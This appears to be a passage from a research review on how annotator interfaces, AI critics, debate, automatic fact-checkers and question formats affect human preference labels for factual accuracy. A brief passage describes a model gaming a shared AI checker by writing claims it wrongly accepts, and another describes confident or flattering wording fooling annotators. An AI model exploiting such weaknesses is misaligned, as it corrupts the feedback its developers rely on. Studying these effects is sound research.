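These annotators couldn't search for themselves, and the explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A better model would be wrong less often, but its mistakes might be harder to notice, since one of the main clues was that the explanations contradicted themselves.

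A developer who wants to show the AI's verdict anyway could ask for the annotator's own judgement first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Asking first loses some of the speed gained from AI help, but it gives the developer an unaided label for every case and shows how often the AI changes annotators' minds, and in which direction.

### Agreement that could be help or anchoring

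Showing annotators an AI label usually makes them agree with it more. The label may have helped them notice something, or it may have anchored them, meaning that they started from it and didn't adjust enough. A study from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems, shows how hard it is to tell these two effects apart.

In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), annotators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged sentences from answers by 45 systems, marking whether the first passage each sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the same sentences and passages. The annotators' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time on 22 topics where they worked from scratch, and 72% of the time on another 14 where they saw GPT-4o's label first.

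The two conditions covered different topics, so some of the increase may be because the second set was easier. Cases where GPT-4o's label was "partial support" and the annotator's was "no support" fell from 15.1% to 8.5%. The largest disagreements, where GPT-4o's label was "full support" and the annotator's was "no support", stayed at about 6%. Annotators seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label on borderline cases and kept rejecting it when they thought it was badly wrong. They may have done this because the label helped them or because they anchored on it.

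Thakur and colleagues then had an independent person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. When the original annotators had not seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the annotator 31% of the time. When the annotators had seen the label and overruled it, the person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the annotator 37% of the time. So even when annotators deliberately rejected GPT-4o's label, they seem to have been wrong more often than it was. The researchers found that annotators had missed supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage, and had sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead of the text. GPT-4o's errors included ignoring the end of a sentence and treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing.

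This makes the AI label look more useful than the annotators' resistance to it suggests. But the independent judge saw only the cases where an annotator disagreed with the label. Anchoring would show up where an annotator accepted a wrong label, and nobody rechecked the cases of agreement. To measure anchoring, a researcher would need to assign the same items at random to annotators with and without the AI label, and have gold labels for every item.

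A second AI judge is a poor substitute for the independent human judge. Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o on these disputed cases far more than the human judge did, with a kappa of 0.60 against 0.29 on the topics that annotators had judged from scratch. Both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support". When two models share a tendency, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

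### Criticism

An AI critic gives annotators something specific to check. For example, it might flag the last sentence of Answer A with the claim that the permit ran for 20 years. An annotator who would never have thought to check the permit can then look it up. Whether this works depends on how many real errors the critic flags and how many false ones.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries that focused on one aspect of a text. Annotators looked for flaws either alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms to read. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden, which annotators found 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. The writers who had planted the flaws judged 73% of unaided criticisms and 71% of aided ones to be valid, so annotators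 weren't accepting everything the model suggested. Annotators took a little over six minutes with or without help.

AI help also made annotators more critical of ordinary model-written summaries. The share in which they found something to criticise rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But most of the model's criticisms were about missing information, and the number of factual errors found rose less.

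The most relevant result for fact-focused comparisons is in the paper's appendix. Saunders and colleagues first tried using criticisms to help people compare two answers, and measured accuracy against the combined verdict of five unaided annotators. Criticisms made the comparisons faster, and human-written ones also made them significantly more accurate. The accuracy gains from the model's criticisms were small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped the task because detecting an effect took too much labelling. The results show that good criticism can improve comparisons, but it's unclear whether the 2022 model's criticism was good enough to do so.

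McAleese and colleagues later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, mainly on computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and others reviewed it with or without the critic's comments. CriticGPT alone caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did alone, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but included fewer invented problems and trivial complaints.

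People working with the critic included more invented problems than people working alone. Critics that list more problems catch more real bugs but also invent more, and McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for collecting training data. False alarms may be especially harmful in a comparison. If the critic finds nothing wrong with Answer A and invents a mistake in Answer B's 20-year figure, an annotator who believes it will choose the wrong answer with more confidence than before. Requiring the critic to quote a source for every objection would let the annotator check it, but would also make the design similar to showing annotators quoted evidence.

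The researchers also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, the researchers asked people to review the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers said the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

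Some of this gap comes from selection, since the reviewers saw only answers that the critic had flagged, and some could come from anchoring on the criticism. Even so, finding a serious problem in about one in four of the flagged "flawless" answers makes the review worthwhile. A developer could run a critic after annotation to choose which approved answers to check again. This could catch false approvals without letting the critic influence the first judgement.

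### Debate

Nakano and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy for one-sided evidence, but experiments with short, one-round versions have been disappointing.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people rather than AI wrote the arguments. Fourteen experienced writers read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and each chose up to three short supporting quotations. A judge then had 90 seconds to pick an answer. Some judges had only the passage, some had the passage and the quotations, and some had the passage, the quotations and the arguments.

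Judges were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments, which is reasonable because one argument in every pair supported a wrong answer.

Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. Overall, people did no better than they did with Wikipedia passages. One problem was that ChatGPT could make things up to support a false claim. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the explanation against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the explanation in favour repeated the false ranking as if Wikipedia confirmed it. Readers could not tell from the two explanations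 alone which one to believe.

The debate display in Jain and colleagues' study also did not help. It had twice as much text as any other display, and annotators may have ignored it.

All three experiments used a single round without rebuttals, and none used models trained to debate. Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may need rebuttals to work, so these results don't rule it out. But for an annotation screen today, the extra reading is hard to justify when quotations alone have done as well or better.

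### Leaving the decision to AI

If AI is more accurate than a typical annotator and much cheaper, a developer may reasonably ask why people should label these comparisons at all. The best-known tool for automatically fact-checking long answers is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a language model to split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, drop the irrelevant ones, and check the rest with web searches.

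*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared SAFE's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people who could use the whole internet. SAFE matched the majority on 84.5% of claims, and each answer cost $0.49 and took 28 minutes to check. A simpler checker called BAFE matched it on 89.3%, and was more than seven times as cheap and four times as fast. BAFE makes one search per claim instead of five, and the paper suggests that SAFE's extra results were often duplicates or distractions.

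At these prices, SAFE could check every claim in a pair of answers for about a dollar, and BAFE could do it for less than 15 cents. Having three people check the same claims would cost around $170 at Niwa and colleagues' rates, and redesigning the interface could not close that gap.

Wei and colleagues reported that the automatic checker SAFE sometimes did better than human annotators, but those annotators were not experts, as Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. A checker can beat people who are tired, hurried or short of sources and still be much worse than a careful fact-checker. The annotators in Min and colleagues' study could use only Wikipedia, so a program that searches the whole web could disagree with them because it had found better evidence. Ordinary annotators are the right baseline for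 deciding whom to employ, but to decide whether the labels are good enough to train on, the developer needs gold labels from careful people with full access to sources.

Findeis and colleagues tested how well AI judges choose the more factual of two long answers. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each question, then inserted errors into one by hand, so the other should win. Their judging system first decides whether fact-checking would be useful. If so, it runs a version of SAFE on both answers and gives the results to a language model, which picks the winner. The system keeps even minor facts because a false side detail could still distinguish the answers. The final model decides how much each fact matters.

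With a simple instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without fact-checking and 81% with it. A more elaborate instruction, which among other things told the model to write its own answer first, raised accuracy to 78% without fact-checking and 80% with it. Better wording alone therefore achieved most of the improvement at much lower cost. Three non-expert annotators per pair declared a tie 18% of the time and were right in about 77% of their other judgements. If a tie counts as half right, their score is about 72%.

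So the best AI judges beat these annotators by a few points, or by eight or nine with ties included. The result probably overstates how well anyone would do on natural errors in one respect, because an inserted error may be more noticeable than one the model would make itself. It probably also understates it in another, because GPT-4o mini may have made mistakes of its own in the supposedly correct answer, which could have given a judge good reason to prefer the other one. Findeis and colleagues recommend using AI judges to complement human judgement rather than replace it. They also note that their system relies on the language model to assess the web pages it finds, so a convincing but false page could mislead it as easily as it misleads people.

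A developer can also build factual comparisons without annotators. One way is to collect several answers to the same question, run an automatic checker on each, and record the one with the better score as the winner. The scoring rule matters as much here as it does with human labels. Another way is to plant an error in a good answer, as Findeis and colleagues did, so that the winner is known without any scoring. McAleese and colleagues found planted bugs very useful for training their critic, because annotators agreed more about which criticisms were good when they knew what the bug was. However, they warn that planted bugs differ from the ones models naturally make. A model trained only on planted errors might learn to detect signs that an error was planted.

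Checkers are also less consistent about false claims than about true ones. *FactAlign* (2024), which trained models to be more factual, scored them with a version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims but 0.82 for unsupported ones. Unsupported claims should decide a factual comparison, so a cheap checker could estimate a model's overall accuracy well and still choose the worse answer in many individual pairs. Similarly, in the TREC results, GPT-4o's labels matched those of annotators working from scratch only 56% of the time, yet the two sets of labels ranked the 45 systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.89.

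The models in all these studies are old by December 2026 standards. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes and leave fewer cases where ordinary annotators do better, which strengthens the case for automating checks of routine claims. Better models help less with claims where the web is misleading, such as Dunn's example of precognition, because they may find the same bad evidence when they search the same pages.

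Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful even if AI becomes the better judge overall. People and AI have different weaknesses, so it is harder for a model to learn to exploit both at once, and people can catch problems that an AI judge might miss or even conceal. The first reason is more practical for factual comparisons. If a developer uses the same AI checker to train and test a model, the model can improve its score by writing claims that the checker wrongly accepts. One way to detect this is to collect judgements from people who haven't seen the checker's output.

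## Whether overall preferences register factual errors

Citations, claim lists and AI critics are unnecessary if annotators already mark down false answers when asked only which answer is better. There is some evidence that they do. Findeis and colleagues planted errors in one of two answers from the same model, and non-expert annotators chose the other answer in about 77% of the pairs they didn't call a tie. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations about the same question, with background material on the screen. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their choice matched an automatic correctness score 41 times (72%).

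Both tests gave annotators a good chance of catching errors. Two answers from one model tend to be similar, so an error stands out more, and background material makes errors easier to spot. Most quick-comparison screens offer neither advantage. There, annotators may miss an error, or notice it but care more about something else. Showing them evidence would help with missed errors, but if they notice errors and give them little weight, the developer has to change the question annotators are asked.

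### What an overall score reflects

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested which errors lower people's overall scores. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some from four language models and some from the original datasets. One group of annotators marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
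- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring formatting or length requirements
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction.

A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Both groups saw two texts at a time but rated each one separately, so their ratings are absolute rather than comparative.

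The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no effect, but they were also the rarest.

Annotators agreed much less about factual errors (0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance) than about refusals (0.94). Hosking and colleagues point out that a refusal is obvious, while checking facts takes much more effort.

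This difference in agreement also makes the regression harder to interpret, because unreliable marks make an error look less important than it is. Suppose that a real factual error lowers the score by one point and that a fifth of the texts contain one. If annotators mark only 4% of the texts, and only half of those contain a real error, the regression will show a drop of about 0.3 points. Despite the low weight, people may therefore care a great deal about facts but seldom know when something is false.

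The researchers also paired some texts with an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly marked the swapped answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence all their other ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking about accuracy in its own question therefore doesn't guarantee that annotators will judge it independently.

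### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. They carefully labelled 300 examples themselves as a stand-in for expert judgements. The table leaves out refusals.

| How the model wrote | Factual errors marked by annotators | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
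|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| With no special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The annotators' marks ranked the types of answer in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on them would choose the authoritative answers, which contained the most errors. Among answers written with no special instruction, annotators marked about a fifth as many as containing factual errors as the researchers did. Among authoritative answers, they marked less than a tenth as many. If annotators who were looking for factual errors missed this many, people giving an overall score probably missed most of them too.

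The exact percentages are uncertain. The 300 examples covered five writing styles, including two that varied how complex the language was, which leaves around 60 per style. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% may therefore amount to only eight or so answers. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. But the gap between annotators and researchers is large in every row.

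Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that people reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident.

The models were Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, two versions of Cohere's Command and, in the second experiment, Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. Current models refuse fewer reasonable requests and make fewer obvious mistakes, so the weights would probably be different today. Their remaining errors are likely harder to notice, which would make the problem with confident wording worse.

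### Planted errors against length

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had people compare answers whose errors were known in advance. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers of about 50 or 100 words to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers corrected them by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some had spelling or grammar mistakes, and others had one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, like the 50 years in the Eiffel Tower answer. The major errors were far more blatant. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

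On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 people judged 5,280 comparisons on a simple screen that made them wait 20 seconds before answering. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the same comparisons. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't professional fact-checkers.

Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, scaled so that a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated answer ten-to-one odds of winning. The table converts their ratings back into how often the first answer should beat the second, counting a tie as half a win.

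| First answer | Second answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | One minor error, 100 words | 52% | 54% |
| Correct, 100 words | Three major errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, 50 words | Three major errors, 100 words | 42% | 69% |

The crowd's choices registered major errors, but only weakly. With thousands of votes, even a 59% preference for the truth becomes clear when the answers are otherwise alike. But the crowd penalised a short answer more than one with three major errors, and more votes would make that preference clearer too. When a short, correct answer was compared with a long one full of major errors, the crowd chose the long one 58% of the time.

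A single minor error made almost no difference to either group, and with only 200 expert comparisons, 54% could easily be chance.

### Length, formatting, flattery and hedging

People say they care about facts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities were in an AI's answers. "Factual and informative" averaged 88.7 out of 100, just behind being helpful and relevant. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models, again out of 100.

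Length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. Among answers to the same request, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and the model. Lists and headings added 1.9 points. Length was also the feature most strongly associated with whether people called their chosen answer factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how factual and informative an answer was, had almost no association with that judgment.

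So the participants may have valued facts and used length to judge whether an answer had them. This is partly reasonable, since longer answers are often more informative and the survey combined "factual" and "informative" in one item. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were true, and the ratings date from late 2023. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

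Flattery matters when a question reveals what the user believes. Chen and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose the user had written, "I've read that the Eiffel Tower was only meant to last 50 years. When and why was it built?" Answer A would confirm that belief and Answer B would contradict it. A paid annotator has less stake in the belief than the user does, but could easily share the misconception.

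The evidence on hedging is more mixed. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment got the lowest quality scores, but the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would by itself lower the scores. In PRISM, refusals and disclaimers about being an AI were associated with a loss of 2.1 points, while ordinary warnings and caveats made almost no difference. People may object more to an answer that avoids the question than to one that adds a caveat. Answer B is somewhere in between, because it gives the fact but casts doubt on it with "if I remember rightly".

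### Choosing without knowing

Annotators are asked to choose even when they have no idea which answer is right. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of the annotators' responses used to train models express no real preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When asked again some months later, the same people may give a quite different answer.

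The researchers found similar behaviour in PRISM. One participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. In 20% of the 683 cases in which someone had rated two very similar exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A *non-attitude* has no preference behind it. A *constructed preference* is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it, and a *genuine preference* is a real view that tends to stay the same. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common either kind is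 among all ratings.

They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, and they accept that people often have genuine preferences when one answer is clearly better. But they also name routine factual answers as content that may give people no basis for a preference. The argument applies well to annotators who don't know the facts, except that these annotators lack knowledge rather than a value, since the Eiffel Tower's permit ran for 20 years whatever anyone thinks. An annotator who picks Answer A may have a genuine preference for detail but no view about which answer is more accurate.

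Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a large dataset won't necessarily average out this noise, because inconsistent responses can lean in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the more inconsistent annotators gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Uninformed annotators may similarly lean towards confident answers.

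Repeating questions would expose annotators who guess at random, but not those who choose the confident answer every time. A better test would be to swap the tone of the two answers but keep their claims the same. Answer A would say "I think the plan was for 50 years", and Answer B would state 20 years without hedging. Annotators who then switch from A to B were probably responding to the tone.

### Correcting for style afterwards

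Public arenas try to remove the influence of style with statistics, without changing the screen. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this on the site now called Arena by adjusting for length and formatting, which changed the rankings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used the same approach on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. The method adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

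$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\Big)$$

Here β is a score for the model that wrote each answer. For each feature of style *f*, such as bold text, Δ is how much more of it Answer A has than Answer B, and γ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The regression estimates the βs and γs from the votes. Ranking the models by β then estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

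After adjusting for everything else they measured, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a difference of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text would win about 52.6% of the time. The same difference went with 8% higher odds for length and 17% higher odds for variety of vocabulary. These effects are small in a single comparison, but each model's style is consistent across answers, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

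Adjusting for style by regression can't recover errors that nobody noticed. Suppose 73% of voters prefer Answer A to the Eiffel Tower question, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If style accounts for 0.6 of the gap, the remaining 0.4 still has A winning 60% of the time. If style accounts for all of it, the answers tie. To put B ahead because of A's error about the permit, the regression would need votes from people who marked A down for it. If nobody did, the votes are the same as they would have been if the 50-year figure were true, and no adjustment for length or bold text can distinguish the two cases.

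The correction can also remove deserved credit. Answer A is longer partly because it includes two additional true facts, so adjusting for length takes away some of the credit for them. Zilinskas and colleagues say their data can't show whether formatting sways voters unfairly or is part of what makes an answer good. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched seven independent tests of ability slightly less well than the raw ranking did, although none of the seven differences was clear. They recommend publishing both rankings. Arena later extended its style control to cover the emotional tone of answers, and also warns that a positive tone may go along with real quality.

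A developer with gold labels could add the number of false claims as another feature. Its coefficient, γ, would estimate how much voters penalise errors. But someone would have to check the facts first, which the quick comparison was meant to avoid.

### Asking about accuracy separately

A separate accuracy question at least tells annotators what to judge. Wu and Aji asked for separate comparisons of accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones when asked a single overall question, but reversed that order when asked about accuracy.

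Asking crowd annotators to rate accuracy specifically didn't help. They gave short, correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which is practically a tie. They also rated long, correct answers well above short, correct ones (1056 against 963), so they were apparently still judging length.

This failure may be partly due to annotators having too little time to look things up. Hosking and colleagues told the annotators who marked errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence per pair of texts. Since median pay was more than £13 an hour, a typical annotator must have spent less than three minutes reading two texts and answering some twenty questions about them. Niwa and colleagues' annotators needed about that long for one claim.

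A question about accuracy may still influence the overall judgement. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the annotators who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the scores from people who hadn't seen the list of error types. Asking about accuracy before the overall choice is therefore an easy way to make annotators give more weight to the errors they do notice.

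### Letting annotators say they can't tell

Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, according to research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite. On an accuracy question, a "cannot tell" button would separate annotators who think two answers are equally accurate from those who have no idea. Developers could then leave the "cannot tell" responses out of the training data, or send those answer pairs to someone with better sources, instead of recording them as 50% labels.

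The button for saying "I can't tell" only helps if annotators realise that they don't know. Suppose 100 annotators judge which Eiffel Tower answer is more accurate. Ten look up the permit and choose B. The other 90 go by the wording, and four in five of them choose A, so A wins by 72 votes to 28. If 60 of those 90 use the button instead and the rest split the same way, A still wins by 24 to 16. B wins only if at least 74 of the 90 use the button. Confident wording makes this less likely because it convinces people that they can tell which answer is more accurate.

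Removing these pairs would also take subtle errors out of the reward model's training data, leaving mostly errors that are easy to spot. Some annotators might press the button just to save effort, much as the WebGPT team felt its annotators overused the question flags.

### Better annotators

Hosking and colleagues think that trained annotators with good incentives could avoid some of these problems. Wu and Aji go further, with a section headed "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" Their experts did far better than the crowd on major errors, although they spent only about two minutes on each comparison. But those errors included obvious ones, such as the ten cups of coffee, and annotators with degrees may still not know specific facts, such as how long the Eiffel Tower's permit ran.

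Screening annotators with a test isn't enough either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 error annotations by crowdworkers on computer-generated texts. The crowdworkers had all passed a qualification task, but the paper judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct. Annotators like these would miss some false claims and penalise some true ones.

Min and colleagues' experienced fact-checkers were much more consistent, but they also had a list of claims and a specified source, so it is hard to tell how much of their consistency came from skill rather than the procedure.

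### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measures how much overall preferences shift when only one fact in an answer changes. To test this, a researcher could take answers from current models in which fact-checkers have already found an error, correct only that error, and have annotators compare each version with the same rival answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, half the annotators would see Answer A with the incorrect 50 years and half would see it with the correct 20, both against Answer B. If correcting the error raises A's win rate from 73% to only 74%, the preferences barely register the mistake, whereas a rise to 90% would mean they register it well.

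The researcher would also vary the tone, length and formatting to see how large a difference in style outweighs an error. The researcher would randomly assign annotators to one of four screens: one with only the overall question, one that asks about accuracy first, one with a "cannot tell" button and one that shows evidence. After choosing an answer, annotators would mark anything they believed to be false, which would separate errors they missed from errors they noticed but accepted.

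This wouldn't be especially expensive. Detecting a change of five percentage points takes roughly 1,600 judgements of each version, or about 3,200 per screen. At the 80 cents per judgement that Lyu and colleagues paid, the plain screen would cost around $2,600. The screen with evidence would cost more, and both screens would need more judgements if the same people judged repeatedly.

If annotators penalised errors almost as much on the plain screen as on the one with evidence, developers could stop paying for elaborate interfaces. If they penalised errors only when they saw evidence, the elaborate interfaces would be worth their cost. If they correctly pointed out the error but still chose the answer containing it, more evidence wouldn't change their choice, and developers would need to collect accuracy labels separately.

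## How the form of the question and the time allowed affect reliability

Developers who ask about accuracy separately still have to choose whether annotators compare the two answers or give each an absolute rating, and whether to spend the budget on many fast judgements or fewer slow ones.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. For the ratings, people scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. For the comparisons, they chose the better answer or called the two equal. When the researchers treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner, the ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

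Most of the disagreements between the two methods were mild. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods favoured different answers in only 14.2%.

Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the remaining mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one annotator's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others, and got 62.7% when counting a tie against a winner as half a match. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time (40.6% full matches plus half of the 45% that paired a tie with a winner). So changing the form of the question seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. This check is rough because combined labels from several people should match each other better than one person matches a majority, so the form may still have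 had some effect.

It is also unclear whether rating or comparing answers makes people pay more attention to facts. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. But in the example they discuss, the annotators who compared answers chose the denser one, and those who rated answers gave it a lower score.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which the same people both rated and compared answers. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students on each pair. They did the ratings and comparisons at different times, with the items reshuffled. Agreement between students, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was similar for ratings (0.48) and for comparisons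 in which students also said how much better one answer was (0.43). The researchers found no evidence that comparisons produce better data, although developers often assume they do.

Students' ratings implied the same choice as their own comparisons only 60% of the time, and the opposite choice 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. But people can also change their minds when they answer the same question twice, and the students never repeated a task in the same form, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

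*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) estimated how often people make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement when they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

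Nearly a third of the choices changed even though the people, the answers and the question were the same, so the students' 60% doesn't show that the two forms measure different things. The gap between strong and slight preferences comes from only 46 and 29 comparisons and could be chance, but it fits with Bai and colleagues' decision to drop the weakest preferences. The study tested how people like an assistant to use their personal information, not factual judgements, so an annotator who has looked up the Eiffel Tower's permit should be more consistent.

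### Ranking similar answers

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how the form of a factual question affects reliability. The study used 100 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with summaries of each article by four models. Some Mechanical Turk annotators rated how consistent each summary was with its article. Others used best-worst scaling, in which they picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries, and each such judgement shows the order within five of the six possible pairs.

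The table shows two measures of reliability. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on individual summaries. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the models' scores from two separate groups of annotators.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/Daily Mail | Split-half, CNN/Daily Mail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
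| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, plus the size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Ranking was much more reliable than rating for the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most of which were accurate and received ratings of 4 or 5. Tang and colleagues think that having to choose made annotators look for differences they would otherwise have ignored. The XSum summaries varied more in quality, and rating them worked about as well as ranking them. Current models' answers probably resemble the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, with few errors and small differences between them, which favours comparison.

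The split-half figures are fragile because each is a correlation across only four models. The alphas are also low for every method. Rashkin and colleagues' full-time annotators reached 0.69 when judging whether news articles supported their summaries, more than twice the best alpha here. They spent about 264 seconds on each summary, while Tang and colleagues' annotators spent about a minute. The projects differed in other ways too, but training and time may matter more than the form of the question.

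Tang and colleagues also had 43 annotators redo 860 judgements a week later. Their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average, which is a lot given that most of the original ratings were 4 or 5.

Another problem with ratings is that one person's 4 may be another's 3. For CNN/Daily Mail, two annotators' score ranges overlapped by only 67% on average. Comparisons avoid this problem, because an annotator who is strict with both answers can still choose the better one.

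The form of the question can affect which model seems to have improved most. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5, then had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained version gained 11.2 percentage points over the unimproved model and the rating-trained version gained 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained version gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained version gained 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same form of question may therefore overestimate the improvement.

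### What a comparison hides

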